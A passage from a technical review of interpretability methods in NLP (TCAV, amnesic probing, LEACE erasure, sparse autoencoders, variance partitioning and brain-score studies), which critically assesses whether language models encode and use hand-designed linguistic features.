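To predict reading level in each language, the researchers then fine-tuned two encoders, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) and a model for that language alone, such as AraBERT for Arabic. They used TCAV to test whether the top features influenced these encoders. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV with examples such as striped textures in photographs.

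For each feature, they collected the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random sentences from the same pool. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart from the vector of the encoder's special marker. If w is the list of weights, the concept direction is

v = w / ‖w‖

The next step measures whether a small move in that direction raises the probability p(k | x) that the encoder gives to level k for sentence x. This is the directional derivative, where h is the marker's vector:

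D(x) = ∇_h p(k | x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of test sentences at level k for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of sentences at level k with D(x) > 0) / (number of sentences at level k)

A score of 1 for nouns at the hardest level, C2, means that a small step towards "many nouns" raises the probability of C2 for every C2 sentence. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wong and Tanner repeated the procedure with 500 or 1,000 random sets per concept.

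### Results in five languages

The expected pattern is a high score at C2 and a low score at A1, the easiest level, except for type-token ratio, where the pattern is reversed. Wong and Tanner looked for runs of neighbouring layers, numbered from 0 to 11, in which most of the ten features followed the expected pattern. Agreement with the human ratings is again measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

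| Language | Sentences | Agreement, best feature-based classifier | Agreement, best encoder | Encoder with the expected pattern | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,822 | 0.75 | 0.83 | BERT | 0–5 |
| French | 1,669 | 0.78 | 0.83 | CamemBERT | 6–11 |
| Hindi | 1,491 | 0.77 | 0.83 | XLM-R | 3–5 |
| Russian | 1,758 | 0.76 | 0.86 | RuBERT | 4–6 |
| Arabic | 1,945 | 0.65 | 0.85 | None | None |

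In Arabic, the logistic regressions separated the top features' sentences from random ones with 0.90 to 0.98 accuracy, but the TCAV scores showed no consistent direction in either encoder. Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic word formation, which fits vowel patterns around a root of consonants, may weaken the link between surface counts and difficulty. Given Emneby and colleagues' result, the regressions may instead have found directions that separate the sentences well but that the encoders don't use.

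### Have the encoders rediscovered the features?

Wong and Tanner's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion, which is that transformers "rediscover this structure" and that the models' better performance therefore depends on features researchers already trust. The pattern appeared in four of the five languages but in only four of the ten encoders. Wong and Tanner also trained each encoder only once and chose the layers after seeing the scores.

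The ten features also overlap too much to count as ten separate pieces of evidence. In every language, at least six of them are either counts that rise with sentence length or measures that fall with it, like type-token ratio. In French, nine are, and the top two, characters and characters per sentence, are nearly the same measurement when each text is one sentence. The 100 sentences with the most characters must overlap heavily with the 100 that have the most nouns or adpositions. The sentences with the highest type-token ratio will mostly be short ones that repeat no word, so its reversed score may reflect the same length effect. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concept directions entangled and warns that the score for one then includes the effect of the other. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the same criticism of both TCAV and probes.

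Difficulty is a more serious confound. Long sentences in README++ tend to be hard, so the 100 longest differ from random sentences in reading level as well as length. An encoder fine-tuned to predict reading level will place hard sentences near each other, whatever cues it uses. The direction towards "long" is then partly a direction towards "hard", and it would raise the probability of C2 even in an encoder that did not use length. Choosing the long and comparison sentences from the same level would remove this problem, but Wong and Tanner drew the comparison sentences at random from the whole pool.

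Using only the 100 highest-scoring sentences also makes "many nouns" a different concept in each language. These sentences are the top 0.8% of about 12,000 in English, but the top 11% of 894 in Hindi. About 11 of the 100 "random" Hindi sentences should therefore be concept sentences too. The method discards the feature's other values as well, although a variant of TCAV fits a regression to continuous values instead.

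The significance test is weaker than it looks because it varies only the random sentences and keeps the same 100 concept sentences throughout. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a concept direction falls roughly as 1/N with the number of random examples, so drawing hundreds of random sets removes most of the noise from that source. But if the gradients for all C2 sentences point roughly the same way, almost any fixed direction will get a score near 0 or 1, and repeating the test with new random sentences will make that score "significant". Wong and Tanner also built directions for the ten lowest-ranked features, which would have been a good comparison, but they report only that a classifier separates those features less accurately. The score also counts the sign of each derivative and ignores its size, so a negligible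 positive effect on every sentence still scores 1.

As Wong and Tanner acknowledge, TCAV can't reveal concepts that the researcher did not specify, so it could not have found, for example, that an encoder relied mainly on topic. This limit matters most for the claim about performance, because the feature-based classifiers already had these features. The encoders' lead must therefore come from other information or from combining the same features better. In Arabic, where the lead is largest at 0.20, there is no sign that the features drive the predictions. The study does show that some encoders, at some layers, respond to a direction associated with long, dense sentences.

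### Removing a property and measuring the damage

A different kind of test removes a property from the vector and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT's final layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from each word's vector.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w.
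3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat until none does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The test has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any removal of that size does. The second gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property explains the damage.

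In the table, BERT can see the word that it has to predict, which is why it starts at 94% accuracy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
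| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest case of information that a model encodes but does not use. A probe finds them with about 84% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, word prediction got worse, so BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

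Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that accuracy and damage are unrelated, and the method removed more directions for some properties than for others. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model may not use a property even when a probe scores well on it.

The loss of accuracy also varied by type of word. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as *rotate* for *and*.

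### More precise erasure

Removing 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers changes it drastically, even though many of the directions overlap. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. Its gentler method makes those averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the older method.

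*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with both methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which again starts at 94.1%.

| Property removed | Older method | Random directions, same number | LEACE | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
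| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the older method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. With LEACE, targeted removal did more damage in all three. LEACE also reduces the apparent importance of syntactic links from 85 points to 7, which leaves the finer part-of-speech tags ranked as the most important of the three. Conclusions about what BERT uses most therefore depend on the removal method. These figures come from single runs, though the differences are large.

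LEACE also shows that a property can be easiest to recover in one layer but matter most to the model's predictions in another. Linear probes recover part of speech best from BERT's middle layers, but erasing it there reduced word prediction performance only slightly, and the largest drop came from erasing it at layer 11.

Because LEACE changes little else in a model's representations, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way in LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is higher than the 2.66 bits per byte from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone, which suggests that erasure at every layer damaged more than part-of-speech information.

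All of these methods remove only the information that a linear function can extract. In the earlier example of a vector that stores two bits, the exclusive-or has no covariance with either bit, so LEACE would leave the vector unchanged and a later layer could still compute the exclusive-or. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with a loss of only 6 to 13 points.

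These experiments removed categories, but LEACE also works for numerical features such as average word length. For a single number f, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − c × (f̂(h) − f̄) / Var(f̂)

where c lists the covariance of each number in the vector with f, f̂ is the best linear prediction of f from the vector, and f̄ is the average of f. This would allow a stronger test of Wong and Tanner's encoders. A researcher could erase average word length from every layer and see how far agreement with the human ratings falls, compared with erasing a shuffled copy of the same feature. To separate word length from sentence length, the researcher would erase only the part of word length that sentence length doesn't predict.

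### Interventions in larger models

Recent intervention work on larger models focuses mainly on grammar. Much of it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a vector using a few of the thousands of components they have learned. Many of these components respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces how models choose between *is* and *are* after phrases such as *the men in the park*. Removing the plural components from the subject noun in Pythia-70M made the model produce singular verbs. Singular components had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

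The same experiments show encoding without use on a small scale. In Pythia, more components marked plural nouns than affected the verb, and one component mattered only when other words stood between the subject and verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that gradients did not reliably predict the effect of a full-sized change, which is another reason to be cautious about TCAV's derivatives.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap between what a probe uses and what the model uses, for a probe that judges whether statements are true. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, only about 12% of the components the probe relied on most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared components flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Truth isn't a hand-designed linguistic feature,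 but probes for such features could show the same mismatch.

An intervention that changes the output can still fail to isolate the intended feature. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) looked for components that detect 13 kinds of grammatical error in six models with up to nine billion parameters. Removing the candidate components made ungrammatical sentences significantly more probable in 59 of the 78 combinations of model and error. But removing an error detector should also leave grammatical sentences unaffected and have a larger effect on ungrammatical ones, and only one combination passed all three tests. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removal raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23.

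In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the units that respond most to each of 67 English constructions in seven models, and found that the models' grammatical performance depends on them. Different kinds of agreement shared many units. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B, disabling selected neurons in the early layers did the most harm to grammar, especially to subject–verb agreement and ellipsis.

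A model may also use only part of the information it encodes. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech, in models that take audio as input. A probe could identify prosodic categories from a late layer's vector, and shifting that vector towards one category made the matching answer more likely, so the models do use the information. Without the shift, however, their answers reflected only part of what the probe could identify.

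## What models learn that hand-designed features miss

Researchers have also asked how much of a model's behaviour hand-designed features can explain. The unexplained part could reflect knowledge of language that the features don't measure, or chance patterns in the data.

### Regressing BERT's output on single features

*Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* tested this one feature at a time. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on a mixture of German, English and Spanish paragraphs, half of them translated. For each of about 19,000 test paragraphs, they recorded the probability p_i that BERT gave to "translated". Then they fitted a separate straight line for each of their 108 designed features:

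p_i = w_j x_ij + b_j

Here x_ij is the value of feature *j* in paragraph *i*. The R² of each line shows how much one feature explains by itself.

Even the ten best features had R² values so small that the paper plots them in thousandths. Because the test set has 19,000 paragraphs, a correlation of about 0.024 passes the paper's 99.9% confidence threshold for statistical significance, even though it explains only 0.06% of the variation. The best features mostly measured how predictable a paragraph's sequence of parts of speech is, or the share of one part of speech, such as adverbs or determiners.

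The low values are partly due to the mixture of languages. German and Spanish use determiners at different rates in both original and translated texts, but each regression fits one line to both languages. Regressions on single features also miss what the features explain together. But a joint linear fit would probably have been poor too, since an SVM with all 108 features classified only 58.9% of these paragraphs correctly, compared with 89.6% for BERT.

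The paper also ranked the features by their weight in the SVM. This ranking correlated only weakly with the R² rankings for the neural models (at most 0.23), and the researchers suggest that the mismatch may be connected to the gap in accuracy. However, R² describes a feature by itself, while an SVM weight describes what the feature contributes alongside all the others. Paragraph length had the largest SVM weight, and most of the other top features were log-probabilities of whole paragraphs, which fall as paragraphs get longer. Features that overlap this much can receive large weights that cancel each other out. Regressing the SVM's own output on each feature would have been a fairer comparison.

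### How much of BERT's accuracy could be topic

Some of what BERT uses beyond the designed features is topic, since the 2022 swap study found Spanish place names among its strongest cues. Borah and colleagues tried to measure how far topic alone could take a classifier on the same German paragraphs. They let two standard algorithms, LDA and BERTopic, sort the paragraphs into topics without seeing the labels. They then gave every paragraph its topic's more common label and counted how often this was right:

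alignment = (1/N) × Σ max(originals in topic, translations in topic)

Suppose one topic has 40 translations and 20 originals, and another has 10 translations and 30 originals. The alignment is (40 + 30)/100, or 0.70. A value of 0.5 would mean that topic doesn't help predict whether a text is a translation, and 1 would mean that topic predicts it perfectly.

LDA's alignment ranged from about 0.55 to just under 0.62 with 2 to 500 topics. BERTopic, which automatically produced 207 topics, had the highest alignment, at 0.62. Borah and colleagues call this value a "topic floor" and recommend judging classifiers against 62% instead of 50%.

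A little of the excess over 50% is chance, because even random labels rarely split a topic exactly in half. In a topic with *m* paragraphs, the more common label would cover about 0.5 + 0.4/√m of them on average. With 207 equal topics and 42,000 paragraphs, that comes to 0.53. LDA reached nearly the same alignment with only 10 to 30 topics, where chance adds about one percentage point, so most of the effect is real.

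Borah and colleagues also describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label, which is too strong. The algorithms looked for themes that divide the corpus, so they could miss themes that a classifier trained to separate translations from originals would use. For example, a speech about fishing in Galicia and one about fishing in the North Sea might fall into the same topic, yet a classifier could use the difference. The researchers point out that some topics may reflect translators' vocabulary instead of subject matter, so the figure could also be too high.

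Removing information from BERT's input gives more direct evidence. In one experiment, the researchers replaced names with tags for places, people and organisations. In another, they replaced every word with its part of speech and used a six-layer BERT they had pretrained on 1.5 million tagged sentences from German Wikipedia. The last row of the table comes from the earlier study of the 108 features.

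| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | BERT | 92% |
| Names hidden in the test data only | BERT | 90% |
| Names hidden in training and test data | BERT | 89% |
| Parts of speech only | Six-layer BERT | 78% |
| Counts of three-tag sequences | SVM | 80% |

When BERT reads only part-of-speech tags instead of words, it does no better than an SVM that counts sequences of those tags. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, since the tag-only version was smaller and had much less pretraining. Still, the result suggests that most of what BERT learns beyond these features is knowledge of words.

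Names account for about 3 points of the 14-point gap between the full text and the tags, but the name tagger missed many names. On a hand-labelled sample of parliamentary German, it found only 42% of them, and *alpen* ("Alps") was still among the strongest signs of original German after masking. The strongest signs of translation again included simple past verbs, such as *besuchte* ("visited") and *entdeckte* ("discovered"), but also *planeten* ("planets") and *priester* ("priest"). The other 11 points therefore mix translators' habits with subject matter, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

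### Reproducing an essay scorer with 61 features

Designed features reproduced another model's output much more closely when researchers used them all together. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied essays by American students in grades 6 and 8, about 12,700 for each of three assignments. Human graders had scored every essay for Expression and for Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics. The researchers fine-tuned a separate DeBERTa model for each assignment and trait. The models' agreement with the graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. The researchers then tried to use 61 designed features to predict the models' scores rather than the graders'.

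| Method | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on averages of six predefined groups of features | 0.33–0.57 |
| Linear regression on averages of groups found by clustering | 0.26–0.55 |
| Linear regression on up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest on all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 |

Hemenway and Wolfe tested only the random forest on new essays and warn that its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. This difference in testing hardly matters, because a regression with ten or fewer inputs can't overfit 12,700 essays by much. It is less clear whether the forest did better because it could use interactions and curved relationships or because it received the individual features, while the other methods received summaries of them. A linear regression on all 61 features would have separated these explanations.

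An R² of 0.81 also leaves more disagreement than it may seem to. The forest's predictions typically differ from DeBERTa's scores by √0.19, or 0.44, of the standard deviation of those scores. With an R² of 0.95, the difference is 0.22 of a standard deviation.

Cohesion strength ranked first by SHAP value in all six forests, and response completeness was consistently near the top. Cohesion strength combines the number of sentences with the share of words that neighbouring sentences have in common. Response completeness is the number of sentences divided by five, capped at 1. Both features partly measure length, and longer responses tend to get higher grades. Hemenway and Wolfe did not report how well length alone reproduces DeBERTa's scores, so length may account for much of the high R² values.

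The forests also relied on mostly the same features for both traits, with 15 to 18 of the top 20 in common. To compare these features with the grading guides, one researcher listed the features that correspond to each guide. The listed features accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance among the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. DeBERTa may therefore judge grammar and punctuation partly by how long and well developed an essay is.

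The evidence for this is limited, because the study's measures of error are crude. Its grammar feature, for example, checks only a few patterns of subject-verb agreement. If DeBERTa's scores depended on other errors, the forest could reproduce their effect only through features that correlate with them. The study also fitted the forests only to DeBERTa's scores, so it doesn't show whether the human graders favoured the same features. If they did, DeBERTa may have learned the preference from them.

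### Similar scores on prompts and optimisation problems

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared designed features with learned vectors on a simpler task. Small neural networks were trained to distinguish 3,000 prompts written for language models from 3,000 blog, Reddit and Wikipedia passages. The networks reached an F1 of 0.822 with 63 designed features (the shares of 18 parts of speech and 45 types of syntactic link) and 0.899 with a 384-number sentence embedding.

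The features achieved more than 91% of the embedding's F1, which is the figure the paper emphasises, but 81% of its improvement over random guessing, which would score about 0.5. The network made errors on 17.8% of texts with the features, compared with 10.0% with the embedding. Giving it the features, the embedding and word frequencies together raised F1 only to 0.902, so the features and word frequencies added very little to the embedding.

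Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, found that language models' vectors and hand-designed features worked almost equally well on a task outside linguistics. They gave five frozen language models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, written descriptions of 1,341 optimisation problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible. A classifier then predicted which of several algorithms would work best on each problem, using either the model's final-layer vectors or features that earlier researchers had designed for these problems. The only significant difference was on bin packing, where the classifier was 4.1 percentage points more accurate with the vectors.

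This tie is weak evidence that the vectors contain the features, because neither kind of input helped much. The best type of classifier beat a rule that always picks the most frequent winner by only about four points. Da Ros and colleagues also found that models often failed to state a feature that requires calculation, such as an average, even when a probe could estimate it from the vector. They distinguish a statistical signal that a probe can detect from a calculation the model can perform.

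### Dividing variance between two sets of inputs

Two inputs can predict equally well because they carry the same information or because they carry different but equally useful information. To tell these cases apart, a researcher fits three regressions, one on each input and one on both. Suppose designed features F explain 30% of the variation in essay grades, a model's vector φ explains 50%, and both together explain 55%.

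| Part of the variation | Formula | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the features explain it | R²(F, φ) − R²(φ) | 0.05 |
| Only the vector explains it | R²(F, φ) − R²(F) | 0.25 |
| Shared by both | R²(F) + R²(φ) − R²(F, φ) | 0.25 |
| Neither explains it | 1 − R²(F, φ) | 0.45 |

The features match half of what the vector explains (0.25 of 0.50). If they were redundant for predicting grades with a linear function, the first row would be zero.

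The shared part can be negative, so it isn't literally an amount of common information. Suppose the target is a signal, one input is that signal plus equally strong noise, and the other input is the noise alone. The first input explains 50% of the target by itself and the second explains 0%, but together they explain all of it, because subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. The shared part is then 0.5 + 0 − 1, or −0.5.

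### Simple features and brain recordings

This way of dividing variance has changed how some researchers interpret comparisons between language models and the brain. In these comparisons, a regression predicts people's brain activity from the vectors a model computes for the text they read or hear. A model's "brain score" measures how well the regression predicts new recordings. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, explained all the variation in one dataset except noise. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word.

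In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same recordings. They focused on two experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan after each sentence. The first had nine participants and 384 sentences, and the second had six participants and 243 sentences.

Feghhi and colleagues first found a problem in how earlier studies had split the data. Those studies assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the text, which makes such a test too easy. Inputs that recorded only which scans came from the same passage, and how close together they were, predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. For their main results, the researchers therefore kept all sentences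 from a passage in the same set.

They then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success a set of simple inputs S could match, where G is GPT2-XL's vector:

share matched = 1 − [R²(S, G) − R²(S)] / R²(G)

In the first experiment, sentence length and position had an R² of 0.0147, GPT2-XL alone had 0.0315, and all of these inputs together had 0.0340. Adding GPT2-XL to sentence length and position therefore raised R² by 0.0193, so those two features matched 1 − 0.0193/0.0315, or about 39%, of GPT2-XL's R². The table gives the published averages over participants.

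| Simple inputs | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| With word vectors that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| With vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| With vectors for sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the first row uses hand-designed features, with five numbers per sentence. The other rows use vectors from trained networks, so the second row shows that most of GPT2-XL's success doesn't depend on understanding words in context, but not that designed features could replace the model. The rows also give shares of what GPT2-XL explained, which was only 3% to 4% of the variation in the recordings. Feghhi and colleagues did not test datasets with much more data per person, where they say complex features might have a larger advantage.

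Length and position matched 98% to 100% of what an *untrained* GPT2-XL explained in the brain data. Feghhi and colleagues offer this as a reason why untrained models had done surprisingly well in earlier studies. It is a simpler explanation than some researchers' suggestion that the transformer architecture itself makes a network more like the brain. Feghhi and colleagues added up the token vectors in each sentence. One of the network's functions gives its outputs a positive average even when the weights are random, so the sum grows with the number of tokens and reflects the sentence's length. The model also adds a position vector to every token, which makes position available.

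*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that, if these findings are correct, brain scores may reflect features of no theoretical interest. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Training models to predict brain activity badly, while preserving their ability to model the same text, reduced their linguistic competence, especially in semantics and syntax. This result would be surprising if brain scores reflected only length and position, although the extra training may have harmed the models in other ways.

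### Separating knowledge from spurious correlation

Recognising a place name such as Bilbao improves a classifier's accuracy as much as recognising a translator's choice of tense, as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data. Testing on data from another source can help to separate the two kinds of cue. In the study of the 108 features, a BERT trained to recognise German translated from Spanish scored 76.6% on German translated from English, while a BERT trained on German translated from English scored 92.4%.

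The 16-point difference isn't all due to spurious correlation, because Spanish and English leave different grammatical traces in German, and those traces are part of translationese. Some of what carries over between the datasets also isn't real knowledge of translation, because German place names are a sign of an original text in both.

*What neural networks know about linguistic complexity* describes a similar problem with models that judge how hard English and Russian texts are. The share of nouns helps explain their predictions, but features like this often reflect a text's genre rather than its difficulty.

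Models may also pick up regularities that have no name in linguistics. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) repeatedly gave GPT-4 six sentences with the same grammatical construction, such as the passive, and asked it to pick the three that belonged to an invented category, such as the "Reverted Focus construction". GPT-4 grouped the sentences the same way 90% to 95% of the time, whatever the category's name or the example in the prompt, yet the researchers could find no grammatical difference between the groups.

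The way sentences were sampled may partly explain that consistency. There were 100 sentences of each type and 100 prompts for each invented name. If every prompt used a fresh draw of six sentences, most pairs that appeared together under a given name did so only once, so GPT-4 could not have treated them inconsistently. Dunn and Eida report that the embeddings also separate sentences that linguists treat as one construction. A hand-designed feature could not measure such a distinction until someone had identified it.

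The clearest test on new data is a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained classifiers to sort prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing, using one collection of prompts for each subject, then tested them on a different collection for each. Guessing would give an F1 of 0.20.

| Input | Training and test prompts from the same collections | New collections |
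|---|---|---|
| 55 designed features | 0.913 | 0.525 |
| 47 designed features, without formatting | 0.893 | 0.605 |
| Sentence embedding | 0.964 | 0.740 |

Removing eight formatting features lowered the score by two points on familiar collections but raised it by eight on new ones, so hand-designed features, like learned ones, can capture quirks of a particular dataset. A researcher can recognise that a count of spaces is probably such a quirk and delete it, but cannot do the same with the 384 numbers in the embedding because they have no labels.

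The embedding lost 22 points on the new collections but stayed well ahead of the designed features, so at least part of its advantage comes from information about the subjects themselves. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 on similar samples with at most a few examples in its prompt, so the new prompts were not especially hard to sort. This suggests that the trained classifiers lost accuracy mainly because they had learned the peculiarities of the first collections.

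## What a subset relation would imply for interpretability

If a linear function could compute every feature in a set like LFTK from a model's vector, the designed features would be a subset of what the model encodes, in a fairly strong sense. Interpretability researchers could draw some useful conclusions from this, but fewer than the word "subset" may suggest.

### Explaining a model in the old vocabulary

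A subset relation would let researchers describe part of a model's representation in familiar terms, such as sentence length and noun share, but it wouldn't show how large that part is. For example, one model might encode only the five numbers computed earlier for *The old dog chased the cat that stole the fish*, while another also encodes that the dog did the chasing. The subset claim would be true of both models, but the five numbers would fully describe only what the first encodes about the sentence.

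The relation also doesn't show that the model uses the features, since BERT's last layer encodes phrase boundaries that its word predictions don't depend on. A complete account of a model has been hard to reach even for researchers who don't limit themselves to hand-designed features. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to break models down fully into interpretable components, but this has proven difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards safety work likely to produce results within 18 months.

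### Test cases with known answers

Designed features are useful for testing interpretability methods because a program can compute their correct values for any text. If a method identifies part of a model as representing legal language, researchers have no such values to check the result against. With a noun count, they can check whether the method finds the feature, how closely its estimates follow the true count across thousands of texts, and whether an edit meant to change the count also changes something else.

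The subset relation matters because a method's failure to find a feature counts against the method only if the model contains that feature. A linear probe that recovers the feature on new texts shows that it does. Noun count rises with sentence length, so a stricter test would have the probe recover only the part of noun count that sentence length doesn't predict.

### Why a model's own units need not match the features

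It is tempting to infer that a model that encodes noun share must have a unit for noun share, meaning one number in its vector that rises and falls with it. This doesn't follow. Let *f* be the share of nouns in a text and *g* its average word length. Rescale both to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose they are uncorrelated. A model could store them as

h₁ = (f + g)/√2

h₂ = (f − g)/√2

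which amounts to rotating the two axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them.

| Text | f | g | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many nouns, words of average length | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average share of nouns, long words | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Many nouns, long words | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

A linear probe recovers both features perfectly, since f = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. But neither unit corresponds to a single feature. The first two texts have the same h₁, and each unit's correlation with each feature is 0.71 in absolute value. If a researcher sets h₁ to zero to test its effect, the probe's estimate of noun share becomes (f − g)/2, which mixes the two features. In BERT-base, a single feature could be spread across all 768 hidden units in this way.

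Some researchers think real models are much tidier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of neurons) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Even if it is right, a neuron's job needn't match any feature on a linguist's list. Cammarata's examples include a neuron that responds to the Titanic and another that first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and eventually *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*.

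### How sparse autoencoders look for better units

If a model's own numbers mix several features, researchers can look for other directions that separate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each of the model's vectors from a few of its learned components. For a vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = c + Σ z_j d_j

where d_j is the direction of component *j* and z_j is how active that component is. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

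‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most activities at zero. A version called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the *k* most active components. An SAE usually has many more components than the vector has numbers. One public SAE for Llama-3-8B has 131,072 components for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The two-feature example shows how the penalty on activity affects the directions of the components. A text with f = 1 and g = 0 has the vector (0.71, 0.71), which a single component along the direction of *f* rebuilds with an activity of 1. Components along h₁ and h₂ need 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, so the penalty is lower with the component for *f*. But a text with f = 1 and g = 1 has the vector (1.41, 0). Separate components for *f* and *g* need a total activity of 2 to rebuild it, while a single component along h₁ needs 1.41. The penalty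 therefore tends to separate features that rarely occur together and to merge features that usually do.

This is a problem for finding hand-designed features, because few of them are rare. Every text has a sentence length, a share of nouns and an average word length, so the penalty makes an SAE less likely to assign each of these its own component. Some widespread properties do get components, though. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some of the components that are active very often track part of speech or position in the text. Many of these frequently active components come in pairs with opposite directions. Since a component's activity can't be negative, a pair can represent values both above and below average.

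An inactive component isn't evidence that a feature is missing either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes "absorption", in which a specialised component replaces a broader one on some inputs. For instance, a component for nouns might not activate on *dog* because a component for dogs already encodes that the word is a noun.

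### Checking SAEs against known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial vectors built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each vector of 100 numbers combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave each SAE the right number of components and level of activity.

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, varying frequency |
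|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors when the features were equally common. When frequencies varied, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% but recovered almost only the most common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors fairly well from features that are not the true ones. Even the most common feature in this test was active only about 6% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about quantities that every text has.

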